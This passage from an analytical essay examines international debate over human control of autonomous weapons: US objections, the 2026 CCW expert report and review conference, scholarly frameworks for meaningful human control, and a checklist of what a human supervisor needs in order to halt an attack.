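Governments also disagreed about whether the listed measures were obligations. Canada wanted states to choose among them based on context. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would turn essential safeguards into options. The Red Cross held that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, though the details will vary. It pointed out that the draft already set no maximum area or duration. Its argument is persuasive for deactivation, because if that measure were optional, a state could adopt all the others and still describe its weapon as under control.

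### The American objection to "human control"

The United States has opposed both "meaningful human control" and the softer "context-appropriate human judgment and control". According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, US delegates argued in 2025 and 2026 that existing law does not require such standards and that they could needlessly restrict legitimate military capabilities. In March 2026 the delegates proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

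The objection is somewhat persuasive against demands for continuous control. These demands face the same difficulty that Horowitz and Scharre found in an earlier demand for a universal ability to abort.

The Red Cross answered this point at the September session without defending continuous control. It said the law requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, though it agreed that the law does not necessarily require them to control the weapon directly. Existing rules already oblige people to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. Someone who lacks this ability, whatever a treaty calls it, cannot tell whether an attack will spare civilians.

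This is a good reply to the claim that control is a new legal standard. It also resembles American policy, since the directive's limits on time and area are a way of controlling effects. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether other states can hold the United States to such limits, which it can currently relax by amending its own directive. The second American claim is that the standard might restrict useful weapons. The Red Cross would presumably agree that it restricts some and consider that a benefit.

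But the reply weakens the case for requiring that supervisors have a usable way to halt a weapon. Control over a weapon's effects requires a halt only where limits set in advance are not enough, such as near an air route. The Red Cross asks for timely deactivation as a further measure, and a state can accept its account of existing law without accepting that measure.

"Good faith" would be a weaker protection than "care". A captain who sincerely believed that the operator had time to check each track would have acted in good faith, even if nobody had ever timed the check. A requirement of "care" might oblige the captain to time it, depending on how courts and armed forces interpreted the phrase. Blame for a nominal halt often rests on what a commander should have found out, so a standard that excused honest ignorance would remove much of that blame.

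### The text of September and the decision of November

The experts adopted their report by consensus in September 2026. Presenting it to the preparatory meeting for that autumn's review conference, in den Bosch said it included a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to put this into practice, and provisions on responsibility. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, also records Austria's regret that a few delegations had introduced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

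Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) attributes the weakening to certain states, including Russia and the United States. The final version no longer mentions design and development, ethical considerations, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons. In August the Red Cross had called the draft's requirements of that kind essential. Their loss directly affects supervision, because operators need to know when a weapon is likely to go wrong and investigators need to trace what it did. Removing the references to design matters too, because an operator can't abort a munition in flight if its designers gave it no receiver.

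Türkiye joined the consensus but, according to the United Nations transcript of the last day, its delegate said the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use. This fits what Israel and Singapore had argued, so a government that later claimed the text guarantees a human the power to halt every attack would face opposition from other governments that adopted it.

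The report broadly describes the weapons it covers as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. The chair explained that a weapon's capability matters, regardless of the purpose of its design. A supervised weapon therefore seems to be included, because it can attack without its supervisor's intervention. The warship would probably be included even when its crew used the setting that requires consent. Like the Pentagon's directive, the report treats a weapon that attacks only a particular formation chosen by people differently from one that searches for anything in a category.

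In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari argues that the wording leaves it unclear what counts as part of such a weapon. In a military network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several launchers may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. A duty to make "the weapon" stoppable would then be hard to apply. If an operator switched off one launcher, the network might assign the same target to another, so a useful halt would have to cancel the target throughout the network.

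The CCW's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked an agreement. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that each state should decide its own forms of human control.

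The conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both assessments are reasonable. The experts now have an instrument to draft rather than just a subject to discuss, but any government that disliked the words "control" or "deactivated" in September can block them again. Until at least the end of 2028, the conditions under which a supervisor works will depend mostly on existing law and each country's own policy.

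### Proposals that go into more detail

Scholars have tried to supply what the official texts leave vague. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), reject a single standard for all weapons. They start from five levels of control that the roboticist Noel Sharkey had set out:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
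2. Software suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects the target and a human must approve the attack.
4. Software selects the target and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects the target and attacks without human involvement.

In their model, the higher forms of human control, at the top of this list, are the default. States could agree on exceptions through rules that take account of the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. A time-limited veto might be acceptable for defences against incoming missiles, while the fifth level would not count as meaningful control. Under this model, the human should guard against malfunctions, be answerable for the attack, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decision.

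An advantage of the default over a list of optional measures is that anyone who wants to give the human less to do must justify it. But it does not guarantee that a permitted veto will work. A warship's defences might qualify for the exception because they shoot at missiles, even though the operator has no time to recognise an airliner. For the human to be the safeguard that Amoroso and Tamburrini want, the rules would have to exclude busy air routes from the exception or set a minimum time for the operator to veto an attack there.

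Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) breaks control into five elements: awareness, choosing and configuring the weapon, control over the context, prediction, and accountability. How much of one element an attack needs depends on the others. If a captain can keep all civilian aircraft out of an area, the operator may need less awareness of each track. If an air route opens, the captain has to compensate, perhaps by loading the flight paths into the software or switching to a setting that requires approval. Kwik turns the framework into a flow chart that designers and military users could follow.

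This fits the way advance limits and the ability to halt a weapon can substitute for each other. It also lets planners under pressure overstate whichever element is easiest to provide. A navy might accept a useless veto because it has "high confidence" in the software's predictions, despite having little evidence from the waters where the ship will sail. To prevent this, the framework needs measurements, including how much time the operator actually has to check a track.

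S. Kate Devitt proposed "advance control directives" (2023) for attacks that are too fast for people to follow, or so slow that nobody could stay attentive. She based them on advance care directives, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Before a mission, commanders would work through the situations a weapon might meet and authorise what it may do in each. They could deliberate carefully while they still had time, and the document would record who had done so.

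The medical comparison is limited because patients accept risks to themselves, while the passengers on an airliner have agreed to nothing in the captain's directive. The directive can make the captain responsible without making the attack fair to the passengers. It also covers only situations that someone anticipated, so it would need a default for the rest.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) would replace "control" with "command" as the standard. Like Matthew Miller's legal model, the change fits the way armed forces work, and it would shift attention from the operator's last few seconds to the earlier orders, limits and preparation. The risk is that "command" could seem to be met as soon as a qualified officer has given an order. The proposal addresses this by still requiring enough time to understand and decide, so it changes the name of the standard more than it relaxes what a supervisor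 needs.

### A checklist for a real chance to intervene

The earlier evidence suggests that a supervisor needs eight things besides a working way to halt the weapon. The table shows which of these the main official texts require. "Partly" means that a text covers the item vaguely, by implication or only for some situations. The Senate column is based on the Arms Control Association's account of the Senate draft, and the UN column covers the December 2025 draft, which predates the September 2026 changes.

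| What the supervisor needs | US directive | Senate draft | Red Cross | Political Declaration | China | UN draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A halt | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Time to notice, judge and act | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Information about this target | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Understanding of how the weapon fails | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
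| Authority to halt without asking | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| A workload that leaves attention free | No | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| A working link | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| A safe default if nobody can act | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Records of selections and halts | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |

Relative to its importance, the time available for supervision gets the weakest coverage. Three texts use expressions such as "timely" or "at any time", but none gives a figure or a way to calculate one. A single figure would not suit both a ship's defences and a planned strike on a building. A rule could instead require armed forces to measure how long trained crews take to check a target, and to treat a weapon as supervised only when crews have more time than that.

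The texts also do not address workload. Limits on the number of attacks, which the UN draft includes and the Red Cross supports, stop one weapon from firing indefinitely, but a commander could still give one operator ten weapons to watch. The directive requires designers to minimise the consequences of failures, including degraded communications. China's phrase "at any time" would, if taken literally, exclude any drone that jamming can cut off from its operator. Neither specifies what a supervised weapon should do when the connection breaks.

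Operators may have the switch in front of them but lack clear authority to use it. An operator who has to ask a captain on another deck before aborting loses part of a twenty-second countdown, and one who expects a reprimand for aborting may wait for permission that nobody requires. The directive comes closest to putting that authority in writing, by requiring clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. A standing order that the operator may halt any attack when in doubt, and must report it afterwards, would cost the navy nothing to issue and would give a later inquiry a record of the operator's reasons.
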